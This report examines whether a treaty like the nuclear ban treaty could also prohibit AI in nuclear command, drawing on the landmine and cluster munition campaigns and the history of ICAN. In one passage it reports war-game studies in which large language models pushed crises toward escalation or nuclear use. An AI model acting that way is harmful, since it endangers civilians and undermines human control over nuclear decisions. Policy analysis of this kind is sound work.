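# Could one treaty ban nuclear weapons and AI in nuclear systems? Lessons from the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

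## Background on nuclear weapons law, nuclear command and military AI

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW, or nuclear ban treaty) is an international agreement, adopted in 2017 and in force since January 2021, whose parties renounce nuclear weapons. No state that has nuclear weapons has joined it. This report asks whether the same treaty, or a new one modelled on it, could also ban artificial intelligence from nuclear weapons and the systems that control them. Two events in 2026 made this a practical question. In July, *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin and Mecklin, 2026) reported that more than a dozen Nobel laureates had signed a declaration in Rome on both AI and nuclear weapons. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) quoted its demand: "We must disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". On 4 December, the parties to the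 nuclear ban treaty closed their first review conference in New York with a political declaration and nine decisions, as *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (Arete News, 2026) reported. Daryl Kimball, a campaigner at the Arms Control Association who spoke at the Rome meeting, argues in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the two dangers can no longer "be understood or governed in isolation". Whether the law can govern them together depends on what nuclear law already requires and where nuclear forces use AI.

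### The non-proliferation bargain

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which does not acknowledge having them. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of those were in military stockpiles for potential use, and Russia and the United States owned some 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads. China had around 620 warheads and was adding to them faster than any other state. North Korea had perhaps 60. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on missiles kept at high alert.

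The main law on these arsenals is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, or NPT. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. They must not hand nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to build them, but the treaty does not forbid them to keep their own. Every other party promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts international inspection of its civilian nuclear material. In exchange, these states get access to civilian nuclear technology and a commitment in Article VI, which obliges all parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

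This bargain binds non-nuclear states more precisely than nuclear-weapon states. A non-nuclear state that builds a bomb breaks a specific rule, and inspectors may catch it, whereas a nuclear-weapon state that keeps its bombs for another fifty years breaks, at most, a duty to negotiate that has no deadline and no inspectors. In 1995 the parties extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, so the states waiting for disarmament lost the leverage that a later vote on renewal would have given them. They have since taken their complaints to the treaty's review conferences, which are held about every five years. The 2015, 2022 and 2026 conferences all ended without an agreed outcome document. Only the 2015 failure can help explain the adoption of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017, but the later two have sustained the grievance.

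The world's total of nuclear warheads has fallen a long way since the cold war and is still falling, as the nuclear-weapon states can point out. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) attributes the continuing decline solely to Russia and the United States dismantling warheads they had already retired. Its estimate of the usable stockpile rose by roughly 130 warheads in a year, and all nine nuclear-armed states were strengthening their arsenals. New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 with no successor. Umbrella states, which have no nuclear weapons but rely on an ally's for their defence, also have reasons to want those weapons kept. In 2025 several in Europe, including Germany, showed interest in adding French and British nuclear protection to that of the United States.

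### Nuclear command and the place of AI in it

Nuclear command is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures by which a state detects an attack, decides on nuclear use and sends the order. Specialists call it NC3, for nuclear command, control and communications, but they do not all define it the same way. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that in China the term refers mainly to software for technical command systems, while in American usage it covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision and the direction of forces. Anyone drafting a ban on "AI in nuclear command" would have to deal with this difference from the start.

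Secrecy limits what outsiders know about AI in nuclear systems. Kristensen and Korda consider it clear that AI now contributes to the development and operation of many of these systems. They report only an assumption about its role, which is that it is used mainly for support work such as predictive maintenance, training simulators and routine monitoring, and not for launch authority, targeting or advice in a crisis.

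The sequence begins with detection, when satellites pick up the heat of a missile launch and radars track what comes over the horizon. AI could sort this data faster than people can, and might give a leader some extra minutes. In October 2025 Su and colleagues found that numerous nuclear-armed states had explored the idea, but they found no direct link between AI and the warning systems a state would need to launch before an attack lands. Four months later Saalman (2026), one of the four authors, went somewhat further in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, listing radars and early-warning platforms among the equipment into which China has built AI. Official sources offer so little that the survey relies heavily on technical, media and industry reports, so this use should be treated as reported rather than confirmed.

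Next, someone has to judge whether the signal is real. In 1983 the Soviet Union's partly automated warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles that did not exist, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Software that makes this judgment can report a false attack or miss a real one, and tuning it to reduce one error generally increases the other. There have been few nuclear crises and no nuclear missile attacks, so a model's training data contains no real example of such an attack. The time for judgment can also be very short. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at targets that included an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to work out whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead.

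At least for the United States, the best official evidence of actual plans to use AI concerns the stage of advising the leader. US military commands nominate and vet targets, and the defence secretary and senior officers advise the president. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that the command "will use AI/ML to enable and accelerate human decision-making" (ML is machine learning). In the testimony, which Saalman quotes at length, he also asked for data scientists and spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" toward adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which suggests that much of the adoption still lay ahead. He promised that AI would stay subordinate to human authority.

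The known hazard here is automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output over their own judgment. Kimball worries that commanders under pressure who receive a list of options from an algorithm may never think of one that is missing. Su and colleagues add that several studies and war games found that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could themselves push a crisis toward escalation or nuclear use. War games provide most of the available evidence, but they are weak evidence about a real command post, since nobody knows which model a state would use or how the state would set it up.

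Very few people can decide to use nuclear weapons. In the United States the president alone can authorise their use. In India that power lies with a Political Council under the prime minister, and in China with the Central Military Commission. There is no public evidence that any state has handed this decision to a machine. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop", though governments disagree about what that phrase means. A rule that covers only the final decision would still allow AI to filter the warnings, help with the assessment and rank the options, and a person who relies on these is in the loop only in a limited sense.

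The order must then be transmitted, which the US Air Force does through a network of terminals, radios and supporting equipment. In China, the order would probably go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units, skipping the joint campaign command to save time. Saalman lists the US network among the areas where AI may have been introduced or is being introduced, for diagnostics and to confirm that the equipment works. This use is routine and probably helpful. AI poses a greater threat to this stage from outside, because it can strengthen cyber operations that aim to disrupt an enemy's nuclear command before launch.

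For the final stage, delivery of the weapon, Saalman reports AI in the precision guidance of China's DF-26 missile and its hypersonic glide vehicles. Such guidance software steers a weapon toward a target that people have already chosen. Saalman also reports AI in the production of India's nuclear-capable Agni and Prithvi missiles, and lists maintenance and planning for the American B-52H bomber as a documented or possible use.

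Time pressure is a major reason for using AI in the early stages of nuclear decision-making. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles on warning, before enemy warheads explode. Outside analysts describe Russia's posture in similar terms, and American officials suspect China of moving the same way. Under such a posture, detection, assessment, advice and decision must all happen within a missile's flight time. Supporters of AI say faster processing gives leaders more time to think, but Kimball expects AI-enabled warfare to reduce the time for human judgment. Both could be right, since a state could gain some time from its own software but lose more to its adversary's.

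### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. An example is a small drone that a soldier launches over a stretch of front to hit any tank its software recognises. Software in a warning centre that reads satellite data and alerts an officer to a missile launch is not an autonomous weapon, because it doesn't select or attack targets. A ban on weapons that select and attack targets would therefore cover the drone but not the warning software, even though an error by the warning software could kill far more people.

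The categories overlap when a weapon that picks its own target carries a nuclear warhead. The usual example is Poseidon, an underwater vehicle that Russia is allegedly developing. Su and colleagues describe it as nuclear-armed and autonomous, and believe no autonomous nuclear system is in operation yet. Even Poseidon would be a borderline case, because a torpedo that steers itself across an ocean to a harbour that officers chose in advance navigates autonomously but does not choose its target.

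Conventional weapons that use AI can also create nuclear risks. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones with AI guidance damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers, and the BrahMos missiles that India fired in May 2025 had AI-based guidance and target recognition. Kimball cites the Indian strike when warning that autonomous weapons could provoke nuclear retaliation. Target recognition alone does not make a missile autonomous in the sense above, but the danger to nuclear command is the same whether or not the missile is autonomous. A treaty that covered only the AI inside nuclear systems would not address that danger.

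### Treaties, protocols, resolutions and declarations

A treaty generally binds only the states that join it. Governments negotiate and sign a text, which becomes law for each state once that state has ratified it and it has entered into force. The nuclear ban treaty places no legal duty on the United States or Russia because neither has joined it. The one exception to this rule is customary law. A practice that states follow widely, in the belief that the law requires it, can bind even states outside a treaty, though not a state that has objected all along.

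A protocol is a treaty attached to a parent treaty, and states accept it separately. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the Geneva forum that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, is a short framework with protocols on particular weapons, including a 1995 ban on blinding lasers. A new protocol would inherit the parent treaty's membership, calendar of meetings and rules of procedure.

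UN General Assembly resolutions on disarmament are recommendations, so a state can ignore one without breaking the law, even if it voted for it. But the Assembly can also convene a conference to negotiate a treaty, as it did for the nuclear ban. Political declarations involve even less commitment. A government endorses the text publicly, but no parliament ratifies it and the next government can drop it. The United States launched a declaration on responsible military use of AI in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it a year later. In March 2025, Su, Chernavskikh and Wan (2025), in *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, found no framework devoted solely to AI in nuclear forces, only passages in broader documents, none of them a treaty. The General Assembly has since adopted its first resolution on the subject.

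A forum's decision rule often determines what it can produce. Under a consensus rule, the chair declares a text adopted if nobody objects, so any single state can block it. The CCW works by consensus and, in practice, so do the NPT's review conferences, which partly explains why three in a row have failed. In the First Committee, the General Assembly's disarmament committee, a majority of the states voting is enough to adopt a text, and no state has a veto. Consensus gives powerful states a reason to take part, but it produces either a text they can accept or nothing. Majority voting lets the other states adopt the text they want, though the states with the weapons may then reject it. The parties to the nuclear ban treaty also adopted their December 2026 declaration by consensus, but the nuclear-armed states, the most likely to object, had no vote.

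## The bans on landmines and cluster munitions

An antipersonnel mine explodes when a person steps on it, touches it or comes close. A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that opens in the air and scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Both weapons keep killing people after a war ends, because mines stay armed and many submunitions fail to explode on impact. These duds "can indiscriminately injure and kill like landmines for years" (Human Rights Watch, 2026). A treaty banned antipersonnel mines in 1997, and another banned cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The campaigners who later won the nuclear ban treaty took their method from these two cases.

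### Leaving the consensus forum

Six organisations, among them Human Rights Watch, Handicap International and the Mines Advisory Group (MAG), founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Several of them cleared mines or fitted artificial limbs in countries such as Cambodia, so they had seen what mines did to farmers and children. The campaign first worked through the CCW, whose protocol on mines came up for review in 1995. After three sessions under the consensus rule, governments agreed in May 1996 that mines must be detectable and that some must self-destruct after a set time. States could take up to nine years to comply, and most antipersonnel mines remained legal.

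Canada then invited the governments that wanted more to a conference in Ottawa in October 1996. On the last day, with almost no warning, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked them to come back in December 1997 and sign a complete ban. A core group of small and middle-sized states, including Austria, Norway, Mexico and South Africa, ran the talks that followed, which became known as the Ottawa process. Austria wrote the draft treaty. Governments had to endorse the goal of a ban before they could take full part in the final negotiation, in Oslo in September 1997. The rules allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

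These rules limited what a powerful state could do. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay and an exemption for antipersonnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. In the CCW it could have held up the text until it got them, but in Oslo it could only persuade the others or stay out, and it failed to persuade them. The conference adopted the Mine Ban Treaty on 18 September, and 122 countries signed it that December, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). ICBL-CMC was formed when the campaigns against the two weapons merged, and it publishes the main annual counts for both, so most of the figures below come from an advocate of the bans. The treaty bans mines that the victim sets off but not those that a soldier fires on command.

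The cluster munition ban followed the same route ten years later. Israel fired huge numbers of submunitions into southern Lebanon in the last days of its 2006 war with Hezbollah, and the duds kept villagers out of their fields. That November the CCW's review conference could not even agree to negotiate a ban. Norway announced its own talks, and in February 2007, in Oslo, 46 states promised to finish a treaty by the end of 2008. They finished it in Dublin in May 2008.

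Survivors lobbied in both campaigns. Tun Channareth, a Cambodian who had lost both legs to a mine, accepted the Nobel Peace Prize on behalf of the mine campaign in 1997. Branislav Kapetanović, a Serbian deminer who had lost all four limbs to a submunition, pressed delegates at the cluster munition talks in Dublin. Officials found it harder to call a failure rate acceptable when they were speaking to him. Britain had hoped to keep two types of cluster munition, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave them up during the final week.

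To win the support of America's allies, the campaigners accepted a clause that lets members fight alongside non-members who use cluster munitions, as long as they discourage the use. The definition also leaves out a few weapons that carry fewer than ten submunitions, each able to find a single target and to disarm itself. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a weaker rule in the CCW that would have banned only cluster munitions made before 1980. The proposal failed because some 50 states objected and the CCW decides by consensus, the same rule that had blocked a ban there in 2006.

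### How stigma is supposed to reach states that never sign

*Reversing the Gun Sights* (1998), by the political scientist Richard Price, is an early and influential account of the mine campaign. He argues that campaigners changed what governments saw as their own interest in four ways. They spread information that turned a routine weapon into a humanitarian problem, and they built networks that reached sympathetic officials. They also tied the new demand to rules that states already accepted, above all the duty to spare civilians and the taboo on chemical weapons, a technique Price calls grafting. Finally, they kept asking governments to justify mines in public, until the burden of proof moved from critics of the weapon to the armies that claimed to need it. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported this last effort in 1996 by publishing a military study of wars since 1940, which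 found little evidence that mines had decided any of them.

Campaigners have since turned this experience into a strategy with ordered steps. The first is to describe the weapon by what it does to its victims. Soldiers are the experts in a debate about minefields and flanks, but surgeons, deminers and survivors can speak about amputees with at least as much authority. This step requires victims, or at least injuries that people can easily imagine. States banned blinding lasers in 1995 before any army had used them widely, but blindness is an injury everyone can imagine.

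Next comes a prohibition without exceptions for particular users or supposedly humane models. The American requests in Oslo show why campaigners insist on this. Had the treaty allowed mines in Korea, or mines that switch themselves off, every army could have argued that its own border was another Korea or that its own mines were the safe kind. A complete ban ends that discussion and makes the weapon itself the offence. (Members may keep a small number of mines for training, and 62 of them do.)

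The ban then has to change how others deal with the states outside it. Allies may refuse to store or transport the weapon or to plan operations around it. Belgium banned investment in cluster munition makers in 2007, and banks and pension funds in several countries dropped such companies. Manufacturers may decide to leave the business. In 1997 Human Rights Watch named American companies whose components ended up in mines, and 17 of them, including Motorola, agreed to stop supplying them. Textron, the last American maker of cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would end production. It cited falling orders and the difficulty of getting political approval for foreign sales, so stigma was probably one cause among several. Armies retrain their officers and buy substitutes, which makes the weapon easier to give up.

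If all this works, a state that never signed finds the weapon harder to buy, awkward to use beside its allies and embarrassing to defend. It may keep some, but it uses them less and tends to deny any use. This makes the theory testable. If a non-member openly makes, sells and uses the weapon without noticeable consequences, the stigma has not affected it.

### Stockpiles, production and casualties

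The treaties' clearest effect has been on their members' arsenals. Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025) counts over 55 million antipersonnel mines destroyed by 94 members. Only Greece and Ukraine had not finished destroying their stocks, years after their deadlines of 2008 and 2010. By the end of 2023, members of the cluster munition convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.49 million munitions containing 179 million submunitions. No country that ratified the convention has used cluster munitions since 2008, according to Human Rights Watch (2025).

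Mine production has also shrunk outside the treaty's membership. More than 50 states once made mines, and ICBL-CMC reports that as many as 40 have stopped, including four that never joined the treaty: Egypt, Israel, Nepal and the United States. Twelve states remain on its list of producers, but only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appear to be actively making or developing them. Open trade between governments had almost ended by the mid-1990s, before the treaty existed. The United States stopped exporting antipersonnel mines in October 1992, five years before the Oslo conference, so the treaty cannot have caused that decision, though the early campaign may have helped.

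The ban on cluster munitions has had a weaker effect on countries that have not joined it. Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) found new production in Iran, Myanmar, North Korea and South Korea. According to Handicap International (2026), Israel signed a three-year contract in September 2025 to make cluster munitions and ship them to the United States. In August 2026 the US State Department told Congress of a plan to deliver nearly 50,000 American-made cluster munitions.

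The UN General Assembly passes a resolution backing the Mine Ban Treaty every year, and the votes are another measure of the treaty's support. In 1997, 142 states voted for the resolution and 18 abstained; in 2024, 173 voted for it, 14 abstained and only Russia voted against. More than a dozen states voted for the resolution for years and then joined the treaty, which suggests that supporting a non-binding resolution can lead a state to accept a binding commitment. But roughly the same dozen states have abstained since 1997, including the United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas. Several of them say that they share the treaty's humanitarian aims but have special security needs. They feel obliged to explain their position, as Price's account would predict, but they have not changed it in 27 years.

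The landmine ban has not ended the harm that mines cause. Earlier editions of the Landmine Monitor put deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives at about 25 a day in 1999 and nine a day in 2013. MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026) gives at least 6,929 for 2025, or 19 a day, the most since 2020. Some 84 per cent were civilians. About half of the casualties were in two countries outside the treaty. The New Indian Express' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) lists 1,891 in Myanmar, where the army and its opponents both lay mines, and 1,602 in Syria, where refugees are returning to land full of old explosives. Homemade mines, usually made by armed groups that no treaty between states binds, caused more casualties in 2024 than any other type. The ban may still have prevented many casualties, because its members destroyed 55 million mines, but no one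 can say how many of those an army would have laid.

The cause of the rise in casualties is easier to see for cluster munitions. *Civilian Casualties Rise, Despite Progress In Eliminating Cluster Bombs* (Scoop, 2021) reported 277 casualties in 2018, 317 in 2019 and 360 in 2020, when old duds caused 218 and new attacks 142. *New report documents continued use, production, and enduring contamination* (Mines Action Canada, 2026) reported 1,063 casualties in 2025, of which new attacks caused 946 and duds 117. DanChurchAid, a Danish aid organisation, names Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as confirmed users in 2025 and early 2026. The convention's members comply with it, and the increase comes from these and other states that never joined.

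Cluster Munition Monitor nevertheless argues that the stigma influences non-members, citing protests by Israel and Cambodia when they believed that others had used cluster munitions against them. This evidence is weak because a government under attack will use whatever accusation is available. Within months of its protest, Israel had also signed the contract to make the same class of weapon for the United States.

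The American record with mines is stronger evidence for the theory, and its supporters have long relied on it. According to Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, the United States never joined the treaty but behaved much like a member for more than two decades. It made no new antipersonnel mines and used them in only a single incident, in Afghanistan in 2002. It gave none away and paid for more mine clearance than any other country. In 2022 President Biden forbade their use outside Korea. Sceptics reply that American forces gave up little, because they had air power and precision weapons and fought no war in which they had to hold a long front against tanks and infantry. The war in Ukraine tested the two explanations.

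### The war in Ukraine and the withdrawals

Russia, which belongs to neither treaty, has used at least 13 types of antipersonnel mine in Ukraine since February 2022 and has used cluster munitions throughout the war. Ukraine, a member of the Mine Ban Treaty but not of the cluster munition convention, has also used cluster munitions. In July 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine because it was running short of ordinary artillery shells to send. Britain, Canada and Spain publicly distanced themselves from the decision, as the theory predicts, but the deliveries continued into 2024.

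On 20 November 2024 the Biden administration announced that it would also send antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, and on 2 December it announced more. This reversed a 32-year export policy and broke the administration's own 2022 promise not to help anyone outside Korea do what the mine ban treaty forbids. On 2 December 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth rescinded the 2022 policy. His memo lifts the geographic limits and lets commanders decide where to lay mines that deactivate themselves after a time. American restraint had lasted through several presidencies, but it was not legally binding, and two administrations from opposing parties undid it in about a year.

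Ukraine told the United Nations in July 2025 that it was suspending the Mine Ban Treaty until the war ends. It argued that Russia's invasion was a fundamental change of circumstances, which can release a state from some treaties. ICBL-CMC answers that the treaty applies "under any circumstances", permits no reservations and bars states from withdrawing while at war. Ukraine also knew when it signed that war was possible. The other members agreed, and declared in December 2025 that the treaty allows no suspension. They had no way to enforce this against a country under invasion, and few would have wanted to.

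Meanwhile, five members that were not at war lawfully withdrew from the landmine treaty by giving the required six months' notice. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munition convention.

| State | Treaty | Gave notice | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Convention on Cluster Munitions | 6 September 2024 | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Mine Ban Treaty | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
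| Finland | Mine Ban Treaty | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | Mine Ban Treaty | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania said it was leaving the Convention on Cluster Munitions because, with Russia next door, it needed every available means of defence. Humanity & Inclusion (2026), formerly called Handicap International in English, said that this exit "further erodes the humanitarian disarmament norm". Twelve days after the exit took effect, the defence ministers of the three Baltic states and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Finland's prime minister followed on 1 April 2025, saying that Finland faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare for a changing one. Less than six months earlier, Finland had joined its Nordic neighbours in a statement reaffirming their commitment to the treaty.

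These governments seem to have left the landmine treaty mainly to keep an option open and to show resolve, and they seem to have expected few consequences. Military need is a weaker explanation, given what their armed forces had said. In January 2024 Latvia's armed forces advised against leaving after a review, and their commander said that far more efficient and modern weapons could do the job. In December 2024 the commander of Estonia's forces told a parliamentary committee that there was "currently no need" to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not regard antipersonnel mines as a critical capability. The generals may have changed their minds, however, and a commander whose government supports a treaty has some reason to say that he can live with it. By March 2025 it was also much less certain that the United States would defend its European allies.

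The departing states were right to expect little punishment. The UN secretary-general, the Red Cross and at least 22 member states expressed concern, 101 Nobel laureates signed a statement and over 80,000 Europeans signed a petition. At their meeting in December 2025, the remaining members recorded their "regret". New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that this text was too weak. ICBL-CMC itself calls the public reaction of other governments "relatively muted". Stigmatisation depends on other states being willing to punish those that leave, and here their allies did not want to, because the departing states were friendly democracies that feared an aggressor already using the weapon.

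The stigma has not collapsed everywhere. The five states that left the Mine Ban Treaty all border Russia, but 162 countries still belong to it, including three newcomers, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, has stayed, so fear of Russia does not by itself determine whether a state leaves. Norway hosted the treaty's final negotiation and started the talks that led to the cluster munition convention, and its government has built part of its reputation on the two treaties. Vanuatu has joined the cluster munition convention, which now has 112 members again.

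These cases should caution anyone hoping to stigmatise nuclear weapons or AI in nuclear systems. Antipersonnel mines were easy to stigmatise because they were cheap and several of the armies concerned had called them dispensable. Even so, the stigma gave way under the threat of war. Stigma alone is therefore unlikely to hold against nuclear weapons, which governments regard as their last defence.

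Physical disarmament has been harder to reverse. Finland destroyed about a million mines after it joined the treaty in 2012, and now plans to acquire a million new ones. *Finland's plan to acquire one million landmines* (Overton, 2026) describes this as a threat to decades of humanitarian progress. Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November that Finland and Poland intend to manufacture millions of mines. Both must pay for them and wait for factories to produce them. A state that had removed AI from its nuclear command could probably restore it sooner, because it would have to retest the software but not rebuild an industry.

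## How ICAN and its allied governments won the nuclear ban treaty

Campaigners for a nuclear ban set out to copy the campaign for the Mine Ban Treaty. Many members of that treaty had mines to destroy, but none of the governments that voted for the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 had nuclear weapons. So the campaigners had to show that a treaty among states without the weapon was worth having. They needed about five years to convince themselves of this and another five to convince 122 governments.

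### ICAN's first goal

At the NPT's review conferences in 1995 and 2000, the parties agreed on lists of steps towards nuclear disarmament. In 2005 the Bush administration, backed by Russia and France, refused to honour them, arguing that an earlier government had made the promises in different circumstances. Müller and Wunderlich (2020), in *Nuclear Disarmament without the Nuclear-Weapon States*, call this the "death knell" for step-by-step disarmament under the NPT. Müller served on German delegations to these conferences for twenty years, so he writes as a participant rather than a campaigner.

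Straight after the conference, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors, also concluded that if the nuclear-weapon states could drop their commitments whenever a new government took office, other states should move the subject to a forum without a veto, as Canada had done with landmines. Ron McCoy, an obstetrician, first proposed a campaign to achieve this, according to the National Museum of Australia's *ICAN wins Nobel Peace Prize*. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, or ICAN, opened its first office in the Melbourne suburb of Carlton in 2006, according to ICAN Australia's *About ICAN*, and held launches in Melbourne and Vienna in 2007.

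Before it sought the ban treaty, ICAN wanted a nuclear weapons convention which, like the 1993 ban on chemical weapons, would both prohibit the weapons and set deadlines and inspections for dismantling every arsenal. Costa Rica and Malaysia had submitted a model text to the UN, and Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon endorsed the idea in 2008. Borrie, Spies and Wan, two UN researchers and a UN official who published a study of the treaty's origins in 2018, cite an ICAN strategy from August 2010 that still aimed at a convention. But nobody can plan the dismantling of arsenals without the nuclear-armed states, and those states were not interested. The campaign against landmines had inspired ICAN, but ICAN had not yet applied its main tactical lesson, which was to pick a goal that willing states could reach on their own.

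### The Red Cross and the 2010 review conference

In April 2010 Jakob Kellenberger, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross, told diplomats in Geneva that he found it difficult to imagine a use of nuclear weapons that would comply with the law of war. A month later the parties to the NPT, including the five nuclear-weapon states, agreed on a final document that included wording Switzerland had pressed for, expressing "deep concern at the catastrophic humanitarian consequences of any use of nuclear weapons".

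The nuclear-weapon states probably thought the sentence harmless. It obliged them to do nothing, and they had put their effort into watering down the proposals for actual disarmament. But the conference worked by consensus, so they had accepted that the effects of nuclear weapons on people were a proper subject for the NPT. *The Humanitarian Initiative and the TPNW* (2021), by Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat and one of the main organisers of what followed, starts its account of the ban with this sentence.

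The Red Cross and Red Crescent movement, which has a national society in almost every country, followed in November 2011 with a resolution that stressed "the lack of any adequate humanitarian response capacity" (quoted by The Simons Foundation, a Canadian disarmament charity). This was a practical claim about burns beds, ambulances and radiation, and governments that were used to ignoring peace marches found it harder to ignore the people who would have to respond to an attack.

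Supportive governments then began to read out joint statements at UN meetings about the harm nuclear weapons cause. Article 36's *A Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons* (2014) reports that the number of governments taking part grew from 16 in the spring of 2012 to 125 in the autumn of 2013, and Kmentt gives 159 for the last statement, in 2015. Even Japan, an umbrella state, could sign a statement because none of them proposed a treaty. Many governments therefore agreed about the harm, but it was still unclear how many would vote for a ban.

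### The case for a simple ban

In June 2011 Switzerland and Norway paid for a workshop on humanitarian approaches to abolishing nuclear weapons, and in September a Norwegian think tank gathered experts in the English village of Amersham. Borrie, who attended several of these events, and his colleagues report that several people at Amersham later helped to bring about the humanitarian conferences. The think tank also examined a ban only on using nuclear weapons. In 2012 ICAN settled on a broader treaty that would still be much shorter than a convention. It would prohibit nuclear weapons outright and leave the details of dismantling them until nuclear-armed states were ready to take part.

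Ray Acheson, who ran the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, set out the reasoning in 2014 with Thomas Nash and Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation with roots in the cluster munition campaign. They did not oppose a convention in principle, but objected that it "places the onus on the nuclear-armed states to lead the process". They feared that a ban on use alone "could entrench the legitimacy of indefinite possession", though it looks easier because even nuclear-armed states say they hope never to use the weapon. They rejected the step-by-step approach, which the nuclear-weapon states preferred, because some of its steps dated from the 1950s and governments used the failure to agree on one step as a reason to take none.

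Article 36's *Banning nuclear weapons without the nuclear armed states* (2013) argues that a ban could be useful even if no nuclear-armed state joined, though it concedes that the idea seems counterintuitive. Its reason is that nuclear forces depend on things that other states control. The paper cites a count of 298 financial institutions with investments in 27 companies that help to produce nuclear weapons. Many of these institutions were in countries without such weapons, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Norway. Members of a ban could also close their ports and territory to nuclear weapons, which would complicate joint military operations.

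The paper also points to how governments interpreted existing law, such as Tony Blair's claim as British prime minister in 2007 that the NPT "makes it absolutely clear that Britain has the right to possess nuclear weapons". The NPT grants no such right, and the campaigners wanted a treaty that could not be read that way. The rest of the case for a ban was the theory of stigma that the campaign against landmines had already tried out.

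Beatrice Fihn, who became ICAN's executive director in 2014, went further and argued that nuclear weapons should be easier to stigmatise than other weapons. They are mainly a tool of political power, she told Sanders-Zakre (2017), in *‘We’ve Done Something Quite Significant’*, and "They're only powerful if people say that they are". She is partly right. No state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so the weapons have worked through what people believe about them, and some governments surely value them for status. But an attacker is deterred by the belief that the weapon will destroy his cities, and stigma does not make that belief false. Stigma could therefore reduce the prestige of a nuclear arsenal without much changing its owner's reliance on deterrence.

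In *Support a Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapons*, Fihn writes that "Banning nuclear weapons is not the same as eliminating them", and hopes only that a ban could become a catalyst. After the UN voted to start negotiations, Fihn wrote that if the world is ever to get rid of nuclear weapons, "it must start by clearly rejecting them". The opposite view, common in NATO, is that states will reject the weapons once they feel safe enough to do without them.

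Kmentt's argument is more modest and therefore harder to answer. Non-nuclear states had asked for disarmament for decades but could not make anyone disarm. A prohibition was "the one concrete action that non-nuclear-weapon states were able to effect themselves". The usual objection is that the treaty will not eliminate a single warhead. Kmentt considers this circular, because it comes from the states whose refusal to join makes it true. He is right about the logic, but the objection also includes a prediction that these states will keep refusing, which his point about circularity does not refute.

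The absence of verification is a more serious difficulty. Kmentt cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as precedents for prohibiting weapons before eliminating them. But the 1972 biological ban had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining it. Advocates of a simple ban could reply that the NPT's inspectors already watched the states likely to join, and that a nuclear-armed state would have to negotiate its own inspections when it joined. That reply works only while nuclear-armed states stay out. Müller and Wunderlich, who are largely sympathetic, say that the resulting treaty has no verification system able to keep a world without nuclear weapons safe.

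A simple ban also had the advantage that negotiators could leave the term "nuclear weapon" undefined, because everybody knows what one is. A ban on AI in nuclear command would need to define its terms.

### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

Norway hosted the first conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in Oslo in March 2013, and 127 states came. The five nuclear-weapon states jointly told the Norwegian foreign ministry they would not attend, but India and Pakistan did. Doctors, relief agencies and climate scientists presented their findings, and Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, concluded that probably no state or international body could cope with the immediate emergency after a nuclear explosion.

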